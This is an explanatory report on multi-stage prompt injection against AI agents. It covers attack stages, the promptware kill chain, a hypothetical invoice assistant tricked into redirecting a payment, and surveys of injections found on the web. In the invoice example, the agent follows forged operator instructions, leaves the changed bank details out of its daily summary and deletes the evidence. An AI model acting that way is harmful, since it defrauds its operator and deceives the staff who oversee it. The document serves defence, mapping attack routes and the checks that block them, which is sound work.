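# Multi-stage prompt injection: how attackers probe an AI agent, forge its operator's instructions and hide their traces, and how each stage can be stopped

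## How injected text can control an agent, and what makes an attack multi-stage

In a prompt injection attack on software built around a language model, an attacker gets text into the model's input, and the model follows it as if it were an instruction. If the software can only answer questions, the usual damage is a wrong or embarrassing answer. If it can send email or move money, the attacker gains some control over those actions. Many newer attacks run in stages. The attacker first finds out what the software can do, then exploits that knowledge in a later stage.

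### How an agent works

An agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools. The operator, the company or person who deploys the agent, writes its standing instructions, called the system prompt, which cover what the agent is for, which tools it has and what it must not do. A user then gives it a task. The model only produces text, so to act it writes a tool call, a request in a fixed format that names a tool and supplies the arguments (for an email, the recipient and the body). The software around the model carries out the request and adds the result, as text, to everything that came before. All of this text, called the context, goes into the model again before the next output.

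*AttriGuard* (2026), a paper about a defence against injection, writes the loop down compactly. At step $t$ the context is

$$H_t = (T_u, A_{1:t-1}, O_{1:t-1})$$

where $T_u$ is the user's task, $A_{1:t-1}$ are the agent's earlier actions and $O_{1:t-1}$ are the observations, meaning the tool results so far. The model draws its next action from a probability distribution that depends on all of $H_t$, and the run ends when an output contains no further tool call. So a web page that the agent opened at step 2 can still affect a payment at step 9. The notation keeps the user's task and the tool results neatly apart, but the model receives them as one run of text.

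Many agents also have a memory, a store of notes that the agent writes in one session and the software puts back into the context in later ones. Memory extends the loop beyond a single task, so whatever the agent reads during one task can influence what it does in later ones.

### Why a model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

Developers use tags to mark each passage in the context as system prompt, user message, tool output or the model's own reasoning. Training is supposed to teach the model to prioritize system prompts over user messages and to treat tool output as information, never as commands. But the tags are also text in the same stream as the passages they label.

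Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how much the tags matter. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different tags and trained classifiers to tell from the model's internal activations which tag was present. Since the text never varied, the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tag. They then ran the classifiers on a conversation about gardening. Passages in the style of the model's own reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% when the entire conversation was tagged as user text, so style outweighed the tags. These figures come from one model, gpt-oss-20b, but the same pattern held in others, where text that sounded like a user still registered mostly as user text inside a tool result.

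People with a background in web security tend to compare prompt injection with SQL injection. Programs use the SQL language to query databases, and a careless program pastes whatever a visitor types into a query, so a visitor who types SQL can run commands on the database. The software developer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022 with this parallel in mind. He explains in his series of blog posts, *Prompt injection*, that the developer of an AI application likewise joins trusted and untrusted text into one string.

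Prompt injection has a similar cause to SQL injection, but the fix for SQL injection does not carry over. Parameterised queries fix SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's input separately, so the database engine never interprets the input as a command. In December 2025 David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* why language models have no equivalent. His example is a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model treats that line as an instruction. A database engine handles commands and values differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) in a sequence. He argues that filters that detect injections, training that favours real instructions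 and markers around untrusted text all try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none.

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) adds two differences between SQL injection and prompt injection that matter to a defender. SQL injection mostly stays within the database, whereas prompt injection reaches whatever the application has permission to touch. SQL injection is also deterministic, while a language model may ignore an injected text today and follow the same text tomorrow, so one blocked attempt is little evidence that the next will fail.

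David C prefers to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a privileged component that a less privileged outsider can persuade to act on their behalf. That means judging a design by the worst an attacker could do with direct access to its tools, and dropping the use case if the remaining risk is intolerable. Vendors largely accept that some risk will remain. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully "solved" (Fortune, 2025). In *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), OpenAI does expect a maximally intelligent model to resist manipulation better than a human employee would. That may well prove true, but it is a weaker guarantee than a parameterised query provides, and the same article recommends designing for the case where manipulation succeeds.

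### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the hostile text into the conversation. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants the text in something the agent will read, such as a web page, an email or a shared document. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake et al., 2023), an early paper on the indirect form, argued that applications built on language models "blur the line between data and instructions". The indirect form is the main concern for an agent that reads mail from strangers, and its victim is the user, who has done nothing unusual.

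*The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) says an injected instruction can change which tool the model selects, what arguments it supplies, and how it interprets the results of earlier calls. The last two are easy to miss because the agent may still call the tool its operator expected. For example, an agent asked to pay an invoice might pay it, but to a different account number.

Definitions of prompt injection vary. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* reserves the term for text from a third party who is neither the user nor the AI, which excludes direct injection. Ye and colleagues count a user who imitates the system prompt as an injector. Anyone comparing published attack success rates (successful attempts divided by all attempts) should check which definition each study used.

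Jailbreaking differs from prompt injection, though people often use the two terms interchangeably. Willison (2024) distinguishes them by their targets. A jailbreak gets a model to produce what its vendor trained it to refuse, whereas an attacker uses prompt injection to exploit an application and may request something harmless in itself. Willison therefore warns buyers that a detector trained on jailbreaks may catch a request for a napalm recipe disguised as a grandmother's bedtime story, but miss an email that asks the assistant to forward the latest sales figures to an outsider. The second request contains nothing forbidden, but it comes from someone the assistant shouldn't take instructions from.

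Brodt and colleagues treat injection and jailbreaking as successive steps. Injection gets the text into the model's context, and jailbreaking then overcomes the model's refusal if the attacker needs it to. If the text asks for something the model would do anyway, injection alone may be enough. The categories overlap in some cases. An injection can override safety rules that an operator wrote into the system prompt, and jailbreaking techniques can defeat a defence that uses a language model to spot injections.

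### What extra stages gain an attacker

A single injected text often fails. OpenAI reports that ChatGPT refuses in most of the attacks the company knows of, which typically try to extract secrets from a conversation. The attacker may not know what the agent can do, may lack the authority to give it orders, or may get caught. A multi-stage attack, or attack chain, is a sequence in which each stage makes the next possible, and the added stages are meant to remove these obstacles.

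Injection attacks can succeed more often when the attacker knows roughly what the agent's internal prompt says. *QueryIPI* (2025) tested attacks on coding agents, which write and run software. Without access to the agent's internal prompt, the attack succeeded 20% of the time on average, with five individual results ranging from 0% to 61%. The average rose to 71% when the attack used publicly available prompts that were similar to the real one but not identical, so an outdated copy from the internet would apparently be enough. Personal details helped less in *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025), where knowing the names of the user and the model raised attack success by only 4.1%, and wrong guesses lowered it slightly. The comparison is loose because the two papers used different agents and attacks, but it suggests that in the reconnaissance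 stage, when attackers probe an agent, they are after its instructions and tools more than personal details.

Injected text has no authority of its own, so attackers impersonate a trusted source by making the text look as if it came from the operator, the user, a tool or the model itself. Ye and colleagues ran 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out private data, and grouped them by how strongly the model's activations represented the injected text as coming from a trusted role. The attacks succeeded 2% of the time in the group where this was weakest and 70% in the group where it was strongest. OpenAI describes a related shift towards social engineering, which uses plausible pretexts to deceive. In 2025, outside researchers reported to OpenAI an attack email that was presented as follow-up on a restructuring project and claimed the assistant had full authorisation to process employee records.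 In testing, it worked 50% of the time when the user had asked the agent to research the day's emails and check every relevant source.

The user can still discover the attack if the agent's final reply mentions a transfer they didn't ask for. *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) tests whether the reply reveals the attack by comparing it with both the user's task and the attacker's goal. A list of completed steps doesn't reveal the attack if every step belongs to the user's task. The agent can therefore hide the attack from the user just by returning to that task and reporting on it normally. Deleting records is a separate step and requires a tool that can do it.

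Each added stage also gives the attack another chance to fail. Based on the *QueryIPI* averages, an attacker who would be locked out after a failed probe benefits from probing first only if the probe succeeds more than about 28% of the time (0.20 divided by 0.71). If a failed probe has no consequences, probing first always helps. The numbers are rough, but they show that a defender can make probing less useful by responding to failed probes. David C similarly advises logging failed tool calls and responding to them, because an attacker will probably have to refine the attack and the failures may reveal its early stages.

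### One text or several, now or later

Attack chains come in different forms, and they look different from the defender's side.

An attacker can send several texts in sequence, reading the response to each before writing the next. To do this, the attacker needs a way to receive the responses, such as the agent's own email replies. Brodt and colleagues describe a January 2026 demonstration of an attack on Microsoft Copilot, in which the assistant kept fetching new prompts from the attacker's server, so the attacker could change the instructions mid-session. When a person writes each message by hand, the defender has time between messages to notice the attack.

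A single text can also drive several steps. In a 2023 talk, Willison imagined an email that tells an assistant to search the mailbox for password resets, forward them to the attacker, then delete both the forwarded copies and the email itself. The text can also direct reconnaissance by telling the model to survey the files and tools it can reach and choose its next step based on what it finds. All of this can happen within one run, so a check is only useful if it comes before each tool call. Even then, the check may miss the attack. *Blocking at the Boundary* (2026) cites one called StepJack that divides a harmful goal into sub-steps that each look innocuous.

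Injected text can also take effect later. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Schneier, Brodt and colleagues, 2026), an essay version of the same work, describes a demonstration in which researchers hid instructions in the title of a Google Calendar invitation. After the victim asked about upcoming meetings, the assistant launched Zoom and streamed video of the victim. In some versions, the instructions specify a condition, such as the user saying thanks, and the assistant doesn't act until it is met. The delay gets around designs in which the agent settles its plan before it reads anything untrusted, because the action happens in a later turn. It can also make the cause hard to trace, because a log that covers only the session in which the damage occurred may show the user saying thanks and the agent misbehaving, but not the injected text. The survival of injected text beyond the session in which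 it arrived is called persistence.

Brodt and colleagues divide such attacks into seven stages, and note that attackers skip, merge and reorder them. The example that follows uses only four.

### The invoice assistant

A hypothetical manufacturing company uses an agent, the invoice assistant, in its finance department. The system prompt tells it to pay invoices that match a purchase order and to ask a person about anything above a set amount. Each morning someone in the department asks it to process the new invoices.

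| Part | What the assistant can do with it | Whose text it brings into the context |
|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | Read suppliers' emails; send, file and delete messages | Anyone who knows the address |
| Internal documents | Look up contracts, purchase orders, payment rules and suppliers' bank details | Staff, and suppliers whose attachments staff have filed |
| Memory | Keep notes on suppliers from one session to the next | The assistant, summarising whatever it has read |
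| Payments | Pay invoices from the company's account | The bank's confirmations and error messages |

The software around the model logs every tool call the assistant makes, with its arguments and result, and the mail server and the bank keep their own logs. The assistant also writes a daily summary for the finance staff, and on most days this is the only record anyone reads.

In a four-stage attack, the attacker might pose as a supplier and email an ordinary-looking question about how the company handles invoices. The assistant's reply reveals which checks it applies and the amount at which a person reviews a payment. A second email contains text that looks like a notice from the company's finance department and gives new bank details for a real supplier, which the assistant saves to memory. Some days later, a genuine invoice from that supplier arrives. It matches its purchase order and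 is below the review limit, so the assistant pays it, sending the money to the attacker's account. This payment is the payload, the part of the attack that does the intended harm. A final injected text then gets the assistant to leave the changed bank details out of its daily summary and delete the emails that introduced them. Apart from the wrong account number, the bank's record shows an on-time payment of the right amount for a valid invoice.

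## Mapping the attack chains that a system allows

The invoice assistant's tools would allow other attacks besides the one just described. A defender who prepared only for that one might add a check on changes to bank details but overlook that a stranger can use the same mailbox to ask for copies of other suppliers' contracts. To find the remaining chains, it helps to list where outsiders' text enters the system, what the agent can do, and how that text could lead to those actions.

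### Drawing the map

MITRE (2026), a US non-profit organisation, mapped attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that acts without continuous human oversight. It matched attack behaviour to entries in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and diagrammed the flow of the attack. It then used the diagram to identify chokepoints, the techniques on which attackers rely. An operator can draw a similar diagram before any attack, using the parts of its own system instead of observed behaviour.

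The defender first lists every source of text that reaches the context and traces each one back to whoever wrote it. The list also includes images and audio if the model accepts them. A source that looks internal may contain text from outsiders. Brodt and colleagues describe AgentFlayer, an attack that researchers demonstrated on the AI code editor Cursor. Support tickets from outsiders flowed automatically from Zendesk, a customer-service system, into Jira, where developers track their work. When a developer asked Cursor to summarise the open tickets, a stranger had written part of what it read. Outside text is harder to spot in the invoice assistant, where the bank writes the payment confirmations but a confirmation may repeat an invoice reference that the supplier chose.

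The next step is to list what the agent can read, write and send. This depends on the permissions of the agent's accounts, whatever task the operator had in mind. According to Brodt and colleagues, the possible damage depends on which tools are available, how far their permissions reach, and whether a person has to confirm an action, so the list should cover these points for each tool. An agent can also read from and write to the same place. In a demonstration against Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, instructions in a GitHub issue (a public discussion thread attached to a software project) made the agent open the user's Gmail and post private email into the same thread. An inventory that listed GitHub only under "reads" would have missed that the agent could also leak data there.

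The defender then marks every store that the agent will read again later. These include its memory and any mailbox, calendar or folder of documents that it searches. Text in a calendar entry or an old email reaches the agent again only if a later question retrieves it, which may never happen. Brodt and colleagues call this retrieval-dependent persistence. Text in a memory that the software loads into every new conversation reaches the agent each time. On the map, the defender draws arrows from the calendar entry to the tasks that search the calendar, and from the memory note to everything the agent does afterward.

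The defender lists the harms last, describing each as a particular tool call, such as a payment to an account that doesn't belong to the supplier. The defender then draws an arrow from one place to another wherever text in the first can affect what happens in the second through the agent, and traces every route from an entry to a harm. A store that the agent both writes and reads creates a loop, so the defender can stop tracing a route once it returns to a place already on it.

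The map is meant to show what an attacker can do after fooling the model, so an arrow stays even where the model would probably refuse. Only a check that software or a person carries out, outside the model, counts as a barrier. The invoice assistant's two payment rules don't count, because they are only sentences in the system prompt. If injected text persuades the model to ignore them, nothing else stops the payment.

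| Where the text enters | Route through the agent | Harm | Barrier outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's email | Memory, then a later payment | Money goes to the attacker's account | None |
| Attachment that staff have filed | Internal documents, then a payment | Money goes to the attacker's account | The judgement of whoever filed it |
| Supplier's email | Search of internal documents, then a reply | Contracts and payment rules reach an outsider | None |
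| Supplier's email | New message to a colleague or another supplier | A fraudulent request arrives from a genuine company address | The recipient's suspicion |
| Email or attachment | Daily summary, or deletion in the mailbox | Finance staff don't learn what happened | None, though the mail server and the bank keep logs |

Both attack routes that lead to a loss of money end in the payment tool, which makes it a chokepoint. Checking the account number there would interrupt either route, however the false details arrived. It would not stop contracts from being sent out through the mailbox.

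A quicker way to check whether a system can leak data is to look for Willison's "lethal trifecta", which Brodt and colleagues adopt: access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and a means of communicating externally. The invoice assistant has all three. But an agent that lacks one of them can still be dangerous, because an attacker can redirect a payment without any private data leaving the company.

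### The seven stages

A map drawn from the system's parts shows where injected text can go. A list of what attackers try to do along the way helps to check that the map isn't missing a route. Brodt and colleagues published such a list, with five stages, on 14 January 2026. Their second version, dated 10 February, adds reconnaissance and command and control, for a total of seven. They call the injected text "promptware", meaning prompts that attackers engineer to behave like malware.

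| Stage | What happens | When an attacker needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Injected text enters the context | Always |
| Privilege escalation | The text overcomes the model's refusal or the operator's rules | When the model would otherwise decline |
| Reconnaissance | The text makes the model examine its own tools, services and data | When the attacker doesn't already know them |
| Persistence | The text survives in memory or in a store the agent searches | For delayed or repeated effects |
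| Command and control | The agent fetches new instructions from the attacker | To change the plan midway; requires persistence |
| Lateral movement | The attack reaches other applications, devices or users | When the target lies beyond the point of entry |
| Actions on objective | The payload does its harm | Always |

Command and control, or remote control, depends on persistence because an agent can keep fetching commands only if it retains the instruction to fetch them. In the ChatGPT ZombAI attack (October 2024), that instruction was stored in ChatGPT's long-term memory and directed it to GitHub pages where the attacker could post new commands. In Reprompt, a January 2026 attack on Microsoft Copilot, the instruction lasted only for the session. Brodt and colleagues count that as persistence too, but if persistence means survival beyond the session, Reprompt had remote control without it.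 Wiping an agent's memory every night therefore doesn't rule out remote control during a long session.

Lateral movement takes several forms, and each adds different arrows to the map. The Morris II worm, a research demonstration, made an email assistant copy the hostile text into outgoing messages, so that the recipients' assistants read it too. The calendar attack that streamed video through Zoom needed no copying, because Google's assistant already had permission to open other applications on the phone. AgentFlayer relied on the automatic flow of tickets between systems. Copying through email matters most for the invoice assistant, because if a supplier also has an AI assistant reading its mail, the company's outgoing email is an entry point on the supplier's map.

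### Probing before entry and cleaning up after

Two parts of the invoice attack fit the seven stages badly.

Attackers can probe an agent before or after they inject instructions into it. In the kill chain that the defence company Lockheed Martin published in 2011, attackers study a target before they break in. Brodt and colleagues place this reconnaissance after entry, when attackers use the injected text to make the model reason about what it can see. But attackers can also simply ask the agent questions, as the supposed supplier did in the first email to the invoice assistant, which contained no injected instruction.

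ATLAS covers both kinds of probing. The overview *MITRE ATLAS*, on a personal website, lists Reconnaissance and Discovery separately among its 16 tactics (a tactic is the attacker's reason for an action). MITRE defines Discovery as trying to figure out the target's AI environment. CrowdStrike's *Introduction to MITRE ATLAS* puts reconnaissance among the early tactics, in which attackers study a model's responses and probe its inputs.

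Kodem's *Prompt Injection Was Never the Real Problem* (2026), a security vendor's review, criticised the five-stage version because starting the chain at initial access sidelines how attackers choose a target and tailor their text to it, which is where many preventive controls belong. Version 2 only partly addresses this, since it places reconnaissance after initial access. Its review of defences also found none aimed at reconnaissance. Injected text that surveys the agent's tools may leave a run of unusual tool calls, whereas a question sent before the injection leaves what looks like a polite email exchange.

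Cleanup also fits awkwardly into the kill chain. Some versions make evasion a separate stage, but Brodt and colleagues treat it as part of every stage. That works well for entry, where evasion means hiding text from the user or getting it past a filter. It works less well when an attacker has already moved the money and wants to delete the emails, because the deletion comes after the payload and needs a different barrier.

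MITRE ATLAS lists a technique for hiding traces, *Manipulate User LLM Chat History*, in which attackers delete or edit messages or start new threads. The entry covers only attackers who have the victim's login tokens or can use the victim's chat interface directly, not injected text that gets the agent to delete messages. PromptRiskDB's copy of the entry files it under Defense Evasion. That category fits poorly, because MITRE defines it as avoiding detection by AI-enabled security software, such as malware detectors, while this technique deceives the user.

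MITRE has since split Defense Evasion into two tactics, Stealth and Defense Impairment, in its general catalogue of attacks on company networks (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). A similar split would suit an agent's map. The invoice assistant can leave the changed bank details out of its summary without calling any tool, but it can delete the emails only because the operator gave it that function.

Scoring the invoice attack on the seven-stage model shows the effect of both gaps. The attack includes initial access, persistence in memory and an action on objective, and arguably privilege escalation through the forged finance notice. The probing happened before entry and the model has no stage for cleanup, so two of the attack's four stages are not scored.

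### Counting the stages in 36 attacks

Brodt and colleagues applied their model to 36 attacks from 2023 to January 2026, many of them researchers' demonstrations, and recorded which stages each involved. Three attacks had two stages, 11 had three, 13 had four and nine had five. Two is the practical minimum because a case needs a way in and a harmful result to count as an attack.

That makes 22 attacks with four or more stages, which matches a row-by-row count of the paper's incident table. But the figure is 21 in the abstract and 15 in the introduction. The 15 is correct for 2025–2026 alone. The 21 may come from a passage on 2024 that mentions two five-stage attacks where the table has three. These discrepancies don't change the overall picture, but they suggest that nobody reconciled the counts when the paper grew.

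The authors also see a trend towards attacks with more stages. No attack from 2023 had four or more, compared with seven of 12 from 2024 and 15 of 21 from 2025–2026. Most of the rise came between 2023 and 2024, and the sample includes only three attacks from 2023. The average number of stages then rose only from 3.75 in 2024 to 3.95 in 2025–2026. If the authors had scored two of the three-stage attacks from 2024 one stage higher, the share with four or more would have fallen from 75% in 2024 to 71% in 2025–2026. They also call lateral movement a standard component of these campaigns, although it appears in only eight of the 21 attacks from 2025–2026.

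The scores could change slightly, because the paper gives no rules for deciding when a stage is present. It treats delayed instructions, which wait for a later cue from the user, as a form of evasion during initial access, but its incident table counts the same technique as privilege escalation in the calendar attack. The table also marks GeminiJack, an attack on Google's Gemini for businesses, for privilege escalation because the victim didn't have to click on anything. That concerns how the text arrived and has little to do with overcoming a refusal. Without the mark, GeminiJack would drop from four stages to three.

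Only one of the 36 entries, an attack called APwT, is marked for reconnaissance. The count doesn't show how often attackers probe, because a researcher who demonstrates an attack on a commercial product can usually study the product beforehand from their own account, and the table has no column for that.

Remote control through prompts is nearly as rare, with two entries, ChatGPT ZombAI and Reprompt. Several other attacks achieved remote control by more traditional means. In one, injected text got the coding agent Devin to run the attacker's code, and the attacker then controlled the machine through Sliver, a remote-control program. For an agent that can run code, the map therefore has to include whatever the underlying machine can reach, as well as the agent's own tools.

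The trend toward longer chains may reflect what researchers choose to demonstrate rather than what attackers do. Brodt and colleagues call their 36 cases "prominent" and "popular" but don't explain how they searched for them or what they left out. At least eight come from one researcher, Johann Rehberger, and Ben Nassi, who co-wrote the paper, also co-wrote the calendar study. Researchers have reasons to favour longer chains, since another one-step injection would have attracted little attention by 2025. Changes in the products also made longer chains possible. ZombAI needed ChatGPT to have a long-term memory, and an attacker could not use an early chatbot without tools to reach other systems.

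The rise could be due to more ambitious attackers, more ambitious researchers or more capable products, and the table doesn't separate these causes. Defenders can still use the table as a list of attack routes that have worked, many of them against widely used products. A route that also appears on a defender's own map is hard to dismiss as theoretical.

### The dispute over the malware comparison

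In the essay version of their work, Brodt and colleagues compare these multi-stage operations to the malware campaigns Stuxnet and NotPetya. Kodem finds the comparison evocative but imprecise, because injected text contains no executable program, often persists only by chance, spreads only where a workflow carries it, and does damage that depends on the agent's permissions. Kodem prefers to call these operations exploits against agentic applications.

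The point about spreading is weaker than it looks, because Morris II did copy itself from one assistant to the next, and ordinary email worms also needed a workflow in which people opened attachments. The point about probability is stronger. An incident responder who removes a malicious program can usually confirm that it is gone, but a poisoned email may sit in a mailbox for months and take effect only if a question happens to retrieve it.

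Kodem's objection to the second stage matters more for mapping attack chains than the choice of the word "malware". Brodt and colleagues place the privilege boundary at what the model will do, while Kodem places it at what the surrounding system permits: the scope of each tool, the policies that software enforces, the isolation of running code and human approvals. Kodem argues that many serious failures involve no jailbreak. The invoice attack supports this, because the assistant is meant to pay invoices, and training a model to refuse harmful requests would not obviously make it refuse that one. A team that saw jailbreaking as the main step to block could spend its whole budget on making the model more resistant and leave the payment tool unrestricted. Kodem sells runtime security products, so the conclusion suits its business, but the argument doesn't depend on that.

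Despite their dispute, the two sides agree on several points. Brodt and colleagues also recognise that not every attack needs a jailbreak, and they want defenders to assume that attackers will get in and to limit what they can do next. Kodem gives much the same advice, and calls the original paper "directionally right and operationally incomplete".

Kodem also complains that the evidence is uneven, with some cases resting on media reports or blog posts. One example from Brodt and colleagues supports the complaint. They cite a theft in early 2025 of about 55 ETH, then worth roughly $105,000, from a cryptocurrency trading agent called AiXBT as financial harm from promptware. But by their own account, the thief gained access to the agent's dashboard and queued commands there, which is closer to breaking into an operator's account than to prompt injection.

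The paper's general answer to objections of this kind is that the kill chain is "a tool for structured thinking, not a rigid taxonomy". This is a reasonable defence of the malware comparison, because a defender can use the seven stages as a checklist without believing that a prompt injection is literally malware.

This does little to defend the counting, though. Kodem asked whether two analysts would classify the same incident in the same way, and version 2 still gives no rules for testing this. A checklist can still be useful when the boundaries between stages are blurred, but blurred boundaries undermine the claim that attacks have kept growing longer since 2024, because rescoring two cases would undo most of that growth.

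Two people who know the system can check a map of its attack chains with little effort by each drawing the routes separately and comparing the results. If only one of them has drawn an arrow from filed attachments to payments, either that person has misunderstood a permission or the other has missed a route that an attacker could use to trigger a payment.

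## Judging which chains are likely: what has been found in the wild

The map of the invoice assistant shows five routes to harm, and its operator probably can't close them all at once. It makes sense to start with the routes attackers already use. But the evidence of which routes they use is uneven, and news reports describe researchers' demonstrations, hidden text on websites and actual thefts in much the same words.

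### Three grades of evidence

A researcher's demonstration on a live product shows that an attack worked under conditions the researcher chose. Many of the 36 attacks that Brodt and colleagues scored are such demonstrations. A demonstration justifies drawing an arrow on the map, but it doesn't show that any criminal has tried the attack.

Instructions for AI systems planted on a web page or in an email show that someone intended to influence a real agent that might read them. Outsiders usually don't know whether any agent read or obeyed them.

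To confirm a victim, an investigator must show that injected text reached an agent, that the agent acted on it, and that somebody outside an experiment suffered harm. The AiXBT theft caused a real loss but involved no injected text. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report from the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a real scam page selling "military glasses". Hidden text on the page told AI ad reviewers that a compliance team had already validated the advertisement, but Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which this kind of attack had fooled a deployed ad checker.

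Unit 42 also rates severity by what the attacker intended, because defenders rarely know which attacks succeed. Injected text can therefore be rated "critical" even if no agent has ever obeyed it.

Laboratory tests are weaker evidence of what attackers do than evidence in any of the three grades, even when their headlines suggest otherwise. Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* describes a test in which researchers at the security company Forcepoint ran benign and injected emails through a single summariser with no safeguards. The test did not involve a live product or an attacker.

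### What searches of the open web found

The most detailed count comes from Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang's *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026). They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. Articles about prompt injection can contain the same phrases as attacks, so the researchers reviewed the matches, some individually and some in groups of similar cases, and kept 12,075 of the 27,860 as injections. These were on 9,676 of the 1.2 billion pages searched, or about eight pages in a million. Further cases from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, brought the total to 15,387.

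Most of these texts are messages from website owners to visiting AIs, and site operators had placed 81% of those in the Common Crawl data. Most of the rest came from people who post job advertisements or similar listings on a platform, and only 1.8% from comments and other user posts. The largest group, 8,894 texts, is meant to make the AI produce garbage or otherwise malfunction. A further aim, found in 4,093 texts, is to restrict the reuse of personal or copyrighted material, and 3,096 are meant to expose automated visitors (a text can belong to more than one group). Only 13 are meant to steal data. The researchers drew their categories from the texts, and none is for fraudulent payments.

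Counting texts can also exaggerate how many people are involved. One template, which tells the AI to send the user to a different website, appears 1,262 times in the data, all on a single host.

Google searched the same archive, whose monthly editions hold 2 to 3 billion pages, and published its results in April 2026. It looked for well-known injection phrases, had its Gemini model judge the intent of each match, and then had people review the results. It found pranks, attempts to promote a business, notes meant to improve AI summaries, and traps for unwanted AI visitors, including a page that streams text endlessly. Some sites carried commands to delete the files on the reader's machine, though Google thought the example it showed was unlikely to succeed. The few attempts at data theft were crude, and Google did not see significant use of the data-theft prompts that researchers had published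 in 2025.

Google's search found a 32% relative rise in malicious cases between November 2025 and February 2026, the figure from the search that people are most likely to repeat. Google gives no counts, so the rise could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. It also doesn't say whether it adjusted for the size of each edition. If one edition held 2 billion pages and a later one held 3 billion, the number of cases would rise by about half even if they were no more common. An increase is plausible, but this figure isn't a sound basis for a forecast.

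Neither search observed agents reading the pages, so Khodayari and colleagues separately tested whether models follow such text. They sampled 100 injections, gave the pages to 13 models in four formats, and asked for a summary each time. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was highest, at 8%, for small models that received the page as plain text. The researchers' explanation is that a page's markup contains clues that a passage is hidden from human readers, and converting the page to plain text removes the clues but leaves the passage. Software that strips the formatting from the invoice assistant's emails would have the same effect unless it also removed the hidden text.

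The 1.6% figure is a poor guide to what a capable attacker could achieve. Some of the low rates for pages with full markup came from long pages that exceeded a model's input limit, which left it unable to produce usable output. The task was only to summarise, and most of the planted texts were blunt orders to drop it. The email about a restructuring project, which gave ChatGPT a plausible pretext, worked far more often. In six runs, the model pointed out the injection but still followed it.

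### Forcepoint's ten payloads and the vendors' interest

Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* lists ten planted texts that Forcepoint found on live websites, also in April 2026, by searching for four stock phrases. One text gives step-by-step instructions for a $5,000 PayPal transfer, and another directs agents to a donation link on the payment service Stripe. A third imitates the tags around a system message in an attempt to send the agent to a site's administration page, so at least one person outside a laboratory has tried to forge an operator's authority.

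Several of the others are hard to see as attacks. One asks the AI to credit the site's author and to keep mentioning cows. Another claims that the copyright owner forbids answers about the page, and then asks for a poem about corn. A third has a label containing the words "AI funnies", which Sewani thinks is meant to disguise the attack if someone inspects the code, though the label may be accurate. A fourth asks for a secret key but also tells the AI not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the hidden answer in a security puzzle.

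Sewani suggests that one payload may have been a test, spread widely to find out which AI systems respond before anyone sends them something worse. If so, it would be reconnaissance in the wild, and whoever planted it could read the result by asking a public assistant to summarise the page. But the text would look the same if its author only wanted to annoy AI systems.

He is more confident that shared wording across sites points to "organized tooling rather than isolated experimentation". The larger data set makes that doubtful. Khodayari and colleagues found even heavier reuse, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of their cases, yet they report no sign of coordination. Much of the repetition could come simply from people copying phrases they have seen elsewhere.

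Forcepoint sells protection against such pages, and Sewani ends by assuring its customers that they are protected. The planted texts are real, but a vendor's interest can affect how it labels them. Sewani files the copyright notice with the corn poem under denial of service, whereas Khodayari and colleagues have a defensive category for copyright notices. Sewani and Unit 42 both describe indirect injection as "actively weaponized", while Khodayari and colleagues call it "not yet a dominant threat". Google sells AI assistants as well as security, so it has reasons to want customers both alert and reassured. A defender reading a vendor's report does better to look at the sample than at the severity label.

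### What changed after April 2026

By April, neither Google nor Forcepoint had found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Later reports describe more elaborate attacks.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, July 2026) describes two campaigns that the security company Zscaler found. In both, the attackers first manipulated search rankings so that agents would be more likely to find their pages. One site posed as documentation for a Python library, a package of ready-made code. It told coding agents that they had to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error, then guided them through a cryptocurrency payment to the attacker. The other site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and told agents to treat it as the authoritative site. These attackers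 had planned how agents would find their pages, what pretext would suit the agents' tasks and how the money would reach them.

Zscaler then ran its own agent against the sites with 26 different models, and four of them made the payment. Because this test ran in one company's sandbox, its 15% failure rate can't be applied to real agents, and it doesn't show that any real agent has paid. The DeBank test is more useful to a defender. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the fake site as legitimate when they had no trusted reference for the real one, but no model did when Zscaler supplied the genuine site for comparison.

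In October, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) covered research by the security company Barracuda on emails that target both the human recipient and the AI assistant that summarises the inbox. The message contained a password-protected attachment and its password for the human, along with hidden text that could make the assistant present the email as legitimate or urgent. It came from a public-sector domain and carried a trusted spam score, which helped it past filters that judge the sender's reputation.

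Another of Barracuda's examples is very close to the invoice assistant. An invoice email contained hidden text instructing the summarising AI to add a fake priority action that changed a vendor's payment details, so that an employee would wire money to the attacker. Mascellino lists it among real-world examples but doesn't report who received it or whether any assistant complied. Barracuda also gave no figure for how widespread the phishing campaign was. Both cases therefore count as planted text, in private correspondence that a web crawl wouldn't reach.

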